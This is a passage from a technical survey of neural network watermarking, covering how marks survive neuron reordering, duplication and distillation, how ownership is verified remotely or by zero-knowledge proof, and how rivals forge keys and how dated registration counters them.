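CANON relies on the fact that neurons added by a copier must not affect the network's output. In the attacks it addresses, the added neurons are therefore silent, cancel each other out, or split the contribution of an original neuron. All three leave regular patterns in the activations. CANON runs a set of probe inputs through the suspect network and groups channels that are active on the same inputs. If the activations in a group are also proportional to one another, it treats the channels as copies of one channel. It deletes the group if the channels' combined effect is zero in every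 later layer that uses them, and otherwise merges them into a single channel.

The later layers then have to change to match. If y is a layer's present output and y′ its compacted output, CANON finds a matrix M such that y = My′. A later layer with weights W computes

Wy = W(My′) = (WM)y′

so replacing W with WM leaves the result unchanged. Suppose a neuron with an outgoing weight of 2 now appears as two identical neurons with weights 0.5 and 1.5. Here M is a column of two ones, and WM = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the original weight.

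In a modern network, one layer may feed several others. A residual network also adds the outputs of different layers element by element, so those layers must keep their channels in the same order. CANON applies each correction throughout the network, whereas repairing layers one at a time could leave two branches with mismatched channels.

The verifier needs some probe inputs, full access to the suspect model, and software that can trace how data flows through it. CANON does not carry reorderings or merges across layers that mix channels in more complicated ways, such as the attention layers of transformers. All the tests used convolutional networks.

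Jiang and colleagues tested nine schemes, including Uchida's, RIGA, DeepSigns, two passport schemes and Lim's signature, on four network designs. Most tests used handwritten digits, and one set used CIFAR-100. The attacks reordered and rescaled channels and added new ones amounting to 20% or 50% of each layer, and up to 100% in the CIFAR-100 tests. The table gives the share of correct bits for five schemes in an 18-layer residual network after an attack that added several kinds of channel at the 20% setting.

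| Scheme | Altered network | Restored, read directly | Restored and matched to the owner's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 45.3% | 60.2% | 100% |
| RIGA | 45.3% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| DeepSigns | 48.4% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Lim's signature | 52.3% | 53.1% | 100% |
| Fan's passports | 40.6% | 60.9% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 100% recovery refers to the last column. For that column, the verifier matches each restored channel with one in the owner's unaltered copy, allowing for reordering and rescaling. If all the channels match, the verifier takes the mark to be the one in that copy. Recovery succeeded by this standard in every run, and RIGA's 97.7% is what the verifier read before the attack.

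Jiang and colleagues describe CANON as not requiring the original model. It can remove the added channels without that model, but most schemes still need it to read the mark. Without the owner's copy, DeepSigns read-outs stayed between 45% and 56% correct in all four networks at the 20% setting. Much of the error came from changes to the order and scale of the channels. When the attack changed neither, direct reading of DeepSigns in the residual network was 100% correct for three of the five attack variants and about 60% correct for the other two.

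RIGA's high score without the owner's copy needs a separate explanation. Its trained extractor may output the owner's bits for almost any input of the right length. Running the extractor on unmarked networks would test this, but the false-positive tests used unaltered marked networks. In those tests, CANON removed no channels and did not change the accuracy.

Requiring the owner's copy is reasonable, and restoration usually takes less than a minute. But comparing the models directly makes the watermark less important as evidence. In a closer test on the residual network, every restored channel in the marked layers matched the owner's copy with no measurable error. A match that exact is strong evidence that one model came from the other, even before the watermark is read.

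The match is exact because the copier changed only the structure. Fine-tuning afterwards would make the weights drift and could hide the proportional patterns that CANON detects, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this combination. They recovered Lim's signature perfectly, but from image classifiers, so their tests do not show whether the method works on recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

### A new network trained on the old answers

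A copier can train a new network on the stolen network's outputs, as in distillation, instead of editing the stolen network itself. Lukas and colleagues call this attack model extraction and distinguish several versions of it. The new network may have the same design as the stolen one or a different one, and it may start from random weights or from a model trained for another task.

Distillation, which trains a new network (the student) on the answers of the marked one (the teacher), generally destroys marks in the internals. If the teacher's neurons had been in a different order, its answers would have been the same, and so would a student trained on them from the same random start. The position of a feature in the student therefore cannot depend on its position in the teacher, and a key that reads fixed positions should do no better than chance.

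Matching neurons by behaviour is unlikely to recover a mark after distillation, because the student may have no neuron that corresponds to the one carrying the bit. In *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, Yang, Dang and Chang (2019) attribute the loss of the mark to its being redundant and independent of the main task. The student learns what it needs to reproduce the teacher's answers, and owners usually design the mark so that those answers do not depend on it.

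Marks in a model's internals can be lost in distillation, according to the few measurements available. Distillation erased Uchida's mark in Nagai's test, and Riaño and colleagues found that a student model could learn the task without keeping the MeMark bits.

Marks made of prescribed answers to secret inputs also tend to disappear, even though they are part of the network's input-output behavior. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, student models trained on the original's predicted labels performed well on all four datasets, but they matched the prescribed answers only at chance level in every test. The copier had queried only ordinary inputs, so the labels contained no information about how the network treats unusual ones.

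A watermark survives extraction better when the network uses the same features for the secret inputs as for its ordinary task. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks this way in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020). Student models extracted from these networks gave the prescribed answer to 38% of the secret inputs on average, compared with 6% for an ordinary watermark. The 38% rate was enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries.

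In *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (2023), a mark of this type survived extraction more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 76% of the time on a traffic-sign dataset. In another test the rate fell to 6%, still above the 0.02% for an unmarked network. The student networks learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which may have carried traces of the mark. Their accuracy was also 6% to more than 10% lower.

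### Whether gradient marks pass to the student

GradSigns looks like the best candidate among the dynamic marks to survive distillation, because its carrier depends only on the function that the student is trying to copy. The mark may still be lost, because the student copies that function only approximately, and two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01·sin(10,000x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 100.

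The GradSigns watermark might survive distillation, because a student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns roughly where the teacher's decision boundary lies, and GradSigns works by tilting that boundary. But GradSigns measures the slope at scattered individual pixels, and ordinary photographs rarely differ in just a few isolated pixels. The student may therefore learn little about those slopes from the teacher's answers, and the watermark could be lost.

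GradSigns has not been tested against extraction, so the nearest results come from MOVE's query test. The evidence there was weaker for students than for a direct copy, but it did not vanish. But MOVE tests for a painted style, so its result does not apply to a string of bits in an input gradient. A suitable test of GradSigns would train several students on a marked network's probabilities, count how many of the 64 bits each one keeps, and compare the counts with those for students of an unmarked network.

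In the table below, "in theory" marks conclusions based on the arguments above rather than on a direct experiment. "Recoverable" means the verifier also needs the owner's copy of the marked model.

| Carrier and read-out | Reordered or rescaled neurons | Added or duplicated neurons | New network trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights, fixed matrix (Uchida) | Fails, recoverable | Fails, recoverable | Fails |
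| Average activations, fixed matrix (DeepSigns) | Fails, recoverable | Fails, recoverable | Fails in theory |
| Activations, trained extractor (DICTION) | Fails in theory, recovery untested | Fails in theory, recovery untested | Fails in theory |
| Input gradient (GradSigns) | Survives in theory | Survives in theory | Untested |
| Weight gradient (MOVE with the model file) | Reordering fails and rescaling survives, in theory | Fails in theory | Detected, but with weak controls |
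| Signs of the hidden state (Lim) | Reordering fails in theory, recovery untested in recurrent networks | Fails, recovery untested in recurrent networks | Fails in theory |
| Charge of spiking neurons (MeMark) | Reordering fails but is recoverable, exact rescaling survives | Fails, recoverable | Fails |
| Answers to secret inputs | Survives in theory | Survives in theory | Often fails, survives in some designs |

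## Proving ownership to someone else

If a mark survives in a copied model, the owner still has to convince a court, an arbitrator or a customer. They usually first encounter the copy as a product or an online service, and can only send it inputs and record its outputs. If the service reports class probabilities, the owner can estimate an input gradient this way, but it takes thousands of queries. Aramoon and colleagues point out that the number of queries matters if the service charges for each one. It matters much less if the copier charges for running time or sells the model as encrypted software, because the verifier can then send as many queries as necessary.

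A verifier usually cannot read activations or hidden states through a remote service, because such services return labels, probabilities or text, and rarely the outputs of a hidden layer. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) describes reading a DeepSigns mark by querying the network with the trigger images and then averaging the activation maps. To get those maps, the verifier needs the model file, or a copier who agrees to run extra software.

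The main mark is inside the model, and a court may want some evidence before it makes a company open that model. An owner can get this evidence from a second, weaker mark in the model's answers. MeMark has an optional mark of this kind, and Riaño and colleagues recovered 24 of its 32 bits with a single query to a language model. A copier can erase it by replacing the output layer, but if the mark survives, the owner has grounds to ask for the model file.

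Once the verifier has the model file, checking a MeMark key in SpikeGPT takes 2.6 seconds, including loading the model. The verifier records 64 of the 1,769,472 charges that a 256-token input produces. The verifier should also compare the model's outputs with those of the service, because a thief could hand over a different network from the one the service runs.

| Carrier | What the verifier needs from the suspect | What the verifier learns about the key |
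|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights (Uchida) | Weights of one layer | Layer, matrix, bits |
| Average activations (DeepSigns) | Activations on the trigger images | Layer, images, matrix, bits |
| Activations, trained extractor (DICTION) | Activations on noise images | Layer, noise distribution, extractor, bits |
| Input gradient (GradSigns) | Probabilities for thousands of queries, or the model file | Images, pixels, matrix, bits |
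| Weight gradient (MOVE) | Model file | Repainted images, classifier |
| Signs of the hidden state (Lim) | Hidden state on ordinary pictures | Key, signature |
| Charge of spiking neurons (MeMark) | Charge of chosen neurons at chosen steps | Secret input, positions, bits |

### Showing the key gives it away

An opponent who learns the trigger images and the matrix can retrain the network until the bits are wrong. Riaño and colleagues tested this on their small recurrent network by giving an attacker the secret input and some of the positions and bits. After 250 training steps, every disclosed bit was wrong, but the undisclosed bits were all correct, even when the attacker knew three-quarters of the key.

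An owner could therefore show part of a key in one dispute and save the rest for another. Half of a 64-bit key is still strong evidence, since an unrelated model would match all 32 bits by chance about once in four billion attempts. *ChainMarks* proposes a similar approach for a mark in the network's answers. The owner derives the trigger inputs from a chain of hashes and presents only the first 20, of which at least 14 must give the expected answer. The remaining triggers stay secret only if nobody can compute them from the disclosed ones. If each input were simply the hash of the one before, the owner would have to start from the end of the chain instead.

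Reading a GradSigns mark through queries exposes part of the key to both the verifier and the copier. The altered copies of each photograph differ only at the carrier pixels, so the copier can identify those pixels from the service's logs. The matrix and the bits remain secret.

*Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks (2019)* distinguishes private verification, by an authority that everyone trusts to keep the key secret, from public verification, by parties who don't need to be trusted. In the private version, the authority first checks a digital signature that ties the claim to the owner, then looks for the watermark that the signature defines. This works for a single arbitrator, but Sheybani and colleagues expect a lawsuit to be harder because the owner may have to disclose the evidence to several parties.

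### Proving the mark without showing it

With ZKROWNN, an owner can prove that a network carries a DeepSigns-type mark while keeping the key secret. The suspect network's weights and the highest acceptable bit error rate are public. The owner proves that they know trigger images, a matrix and a string of bits for which the network's error rate stays within that limit, without revealing any of the three.

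To do this, Sheybani and colleagues write the reading procedure as a list of equations, called an arithmetic circuit. The circuit covers every step from running the network to comparing the result with the owner's bits. The proof shows that the owner knows hidden values that satisfy all the equations. Such circuits handle fractions poorly, so the researchers scale the numbers up and drop the remaining decimals. They also replace the sigmoid with a polynomial.

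The sigmoid is unnecessary, since comparing the product with zero would give the same bits. It takes 454,656 equations for 128 numbers, while the threshold takes 8,704.

A trusted party first generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The table gives the results for a 32-bit mark in the first hidden layer, measured on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory.

| | Plain network, digits | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 |
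|---|---|---|
| Equations | 2,093,648 | 590,624 |
| Generating the keys | 68 s | 32 s |
| Making the proof | 45 s | 11 s |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Size of the checking key | 16 MB | 35 KB |
| Checking the proof | 29 ms | 1 ms |

The owner makes the proof once, and anyone with the checking key can verify it. But a suspect model with different weights requires a new proof, and one with a different design also requires a new circuit and new keys. For the digit network, Sheybani and colleagues ran short of memory and computed a small part of the first multiplication outside the circuit, so the proof does not seem to cover that part. They list the choice of marked layer among the secrets, but the circuit stops at that layer, so the circuit's structure probably reveals which layer it is.

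Both networks are tiny by current standards. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension to large language models only as a possibility. Two members of that team had worked on ZKROWNN.

Other recent systems apply zero-knowledge proofs to what a model generates. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign (2025)* does this for program code, and *PVMark (2025)* does it for watermarks in language models' text. *ZK-WAGON (2025)* hides the proof in the least significant bits of a generated image. None of the three proves that a mark is present in a network's activations.

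ZKROWNN's circuit also does not check when the claimant chose the key, which is a more basic problem. Anyone could run some images through a network, multiply the average activations by a random matrix and declare the resulting bits to be their watermark. The error rate would be zero, and the claimant could make a valid proof without having marked anything. Sheybani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the prover follows the protocol.

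### Fitting a key to someone else's model

A rival can also choose the bits first, for example to spell a company's name, and then find a key that produces them. With a linear projection this is easy. Let **μ** be the average activation vector of a model the rival did not make, with M entries. For each bit bⱼ, the rival needs a column aⱼ of the matrix such that

μ·aⱼ = 1 if bⱼ = 1, and μ·aⱼ = −1 if bⱼ = 0.

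The model is fixed, so the entries of **μ** are known and the entries of aⱼ are unknown. Each bit gives one equation with M unknowns, which has a solution whenever at least one activation is not zero. Each bit also has its own column in the matrix, so the equations can be solved independently. N bits require only N free entries, and the matrix has M × N.

The capacity limit that an honest owner faces does not apply here, because a forger can add columns without limit.

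The rival can build a matrix that gives the right bits without solving the equations, by drawing each column at random and reversing all its signs if it gives the wrong bit. Suppose the activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), the rival wants a 1, and the random column is (−1, 1, 0). The product is −0.7, which reads as a 0. The reversed column (1, −1, 0) gives 0.7, which reads as a 1. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, the finished matrix looks just like one drawn honestly.

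The same argument works for any vector, including averaged weights or the input gradient. *FedSOV (2023)* proves it for a scheme that marks the weights of a jointly trained model. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification (2019)*, Fan and colleagues forged marks for two published schemes, one that marks the weights and one that marks the answers. The forged marks had a detection rate of 100%, and making them took little computation and no original training data. After the network was fine-tuned for other tasks, the forged trigger images survived slightly better than the genuine ones, so surviving an attack is not evidence that a mark is genuine.

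Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *FreeMark*, use essentially the same operation to protect a model. They draw a random vector r and train a matrix A to turn it into the owner's bits. They then store the difference d = αf − r, where f is the average activation vector of the owner's model and α is a scaling factor. For a suspect with average activations f′, the verifier computes

A(αf′ − d) = A(r + α(f′ − f)).

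An exact copy has f′ = f, so the bits come out correctly even though nobody has changed the model. Chen and colleagues recovered all 512 bits in each of five networks, while separately trained networks of the same design gave error rates of 47% to 52%. The 200 random keys they tried on each network also failed, but a rival doesn't need to guess, because running FreeMark on the same model produces a key that works. The scheme therefore depends on a trusted third party that stores the keys, and on when it received them.

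A key can also be forged without a matrix. On an unmarked network, Riaño and colleagues chose neurons and bit values that already agreed, and all 32 bits matched, compared with 13 for an honest random key. The forged key also got the highest possible score for how far the charges were from the firing threshold, which was higher than the genuine keys scored. When they could change only the secret input, they matched just 18 bits, so fixing the neurons and bit values in advance made forging much harder in that test.

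A learned extractor, like the one in DICTION, gives a forger at least as much freedom as a matrix does. The forger can train it to output the chosen bits for one model and random bits for others. DICTION already trains its extractor to output random bits for the original model.

### Deriving the key from an identity

GradSigns derives the bits and the matrix by hashing a message that identifies the owner, so a rival can no longer adjust the matrix one column at a time.

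But the rival can try many messages, such as the company's name followed by different licence numbers. With a 64-bit mark and a threshold of 44 matching bits, a random key passes about once in 540 attempts. The rival measures the gradient once, and each further attempt takes only a hash and a matrix multiplication. *SSL-WM (2022)* hashes the owner's identity together with a secret key to make a trigger pattern, and notes that an adversary can invent a plausible identity and pick keys at random. NeuralMark's stricter threshold makes such a search infeasible.

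The hash should also cover everything in the key. In GradSigns, the owner chooses the target class and the carrier pixels separately, so a rival could keep the message fixed and search for pixels that give the right bits. But hashing cannot stop a rival with enough data from training a second mark into the model, as the GradSigns forging test showed.

Rivals can forge passports too. A direct search for replacement scale factors recovers only part of the accuracy, because the factors' signs rarely change during training. The attack in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* passes the factors through a small trainable network, which makes it easier for their signs to change. With less than 10% of the training data, it brought accuracy to within 2% of the original. Chen, Tian and colleagues, who designed the attack, say it extends to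 DeepSigns and Uchida's scheme.

### Registering the key with a date

A forger fits a key to the model after seeing it, so a dated record of the key can expose the forgery. Before releasing a model marked with MeMark, the owner hashes the key together with the owner's identity, the release name and a hash of the model file, then sends the result to an outside timestamp service. In a dispute, the owner reveals the hashed values, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that the timestamp predates the suspect model's release. Riaño and colleagues adapted this procedure from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who studied false ownership claims.

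*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* uses a similar record for trigger inputs. Without one, a rival could query a finished model on arbitrary inputs and present its answers as a watermark. Wang and Kerschbaum treat timestamping as separate from the watermarking algorithm, so it can support a watermark in any carrier.

Registration could also fix the gap in ZKROWNN. The registered hash would become a public input, and the circuit would check that the hidden key hashes to it. The proof would then show that the key existed by the registration date, but it would take more computation because the circuit would have to hash the trigger images and the matrix.

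A date still leaves several ways to make a false claim:

- **Registering many keys.** Riaño and colleagues warn that one of them may later match an unrelated model. Under their threshold of 51 bits out of 64, someone who registered a million random keys would have about a 60% chance of at least one match. A verifier who knew the number of registrations could require more matching bits.
- **Registering before the real owner.** When Riaño and colleagues added a second MeMark key to a marked network, both marks remained readable. The earlier date decides between them, but an owner who never registered a key could lose to a thief who did.
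- **Registering a key for a public model.** A rival could fit a key to a freely available pre-trained model, register it and later accuse people who fine-tune that model. The date would be genuine, so the verifier also has to find out who made the registered model.

If the copier has reordered the neurons, the verifier also has to match them by behaviour before using the registered positions.

### The MPAI specification

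MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence), a standards organisation, published a specification of neural network watermarking technologies in May 2026. The specification describes three methods and reports measurements of their effect on the network's performance, their robustness and the computation they require.

Two of the methods use static carriers. No-Constraint Traceability changes the values of secretly chosen weights, and the verifier later checks whether those weights still correlate with the recorded values. Regularization Term Watermarking is Uchida's scheme. The third method, Trigger-Based Watermarking, trains the network to give prescribed answers to secret images. Its carrier is dynamic in the broad sense, because the answers depend on the input, but none of the three methods uses hidden activations, gradients or recurrent hidden states.

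On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, Uchida's mark had no bit errors after added noise, pruning, rounding of the weights, or up to ten passes of fine-tuning. It increased training time by about 17%, compared with 63% for the trigger-based mark. The trigger-based mark counts as present if more than 40% of the answers to the trigger inputs are right. Pruning half the weights of the smaller classifier reduced that share to 30%, but also more than doubled the classification error.

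The specification reports overwriting results only for No-Constraint Traceability, although overwriting is the best-known weakness of Uchida's scheme. Its robustness tests do not include reordered neurons. It also excludes cryptographic tools, so it provides no standard way to register a key, prove a mark in zero knowledge or decide between two people who can both read a mark. Developers can propose further methods by submitting a description, software and training details, so a later version could include activation or gradient marks.
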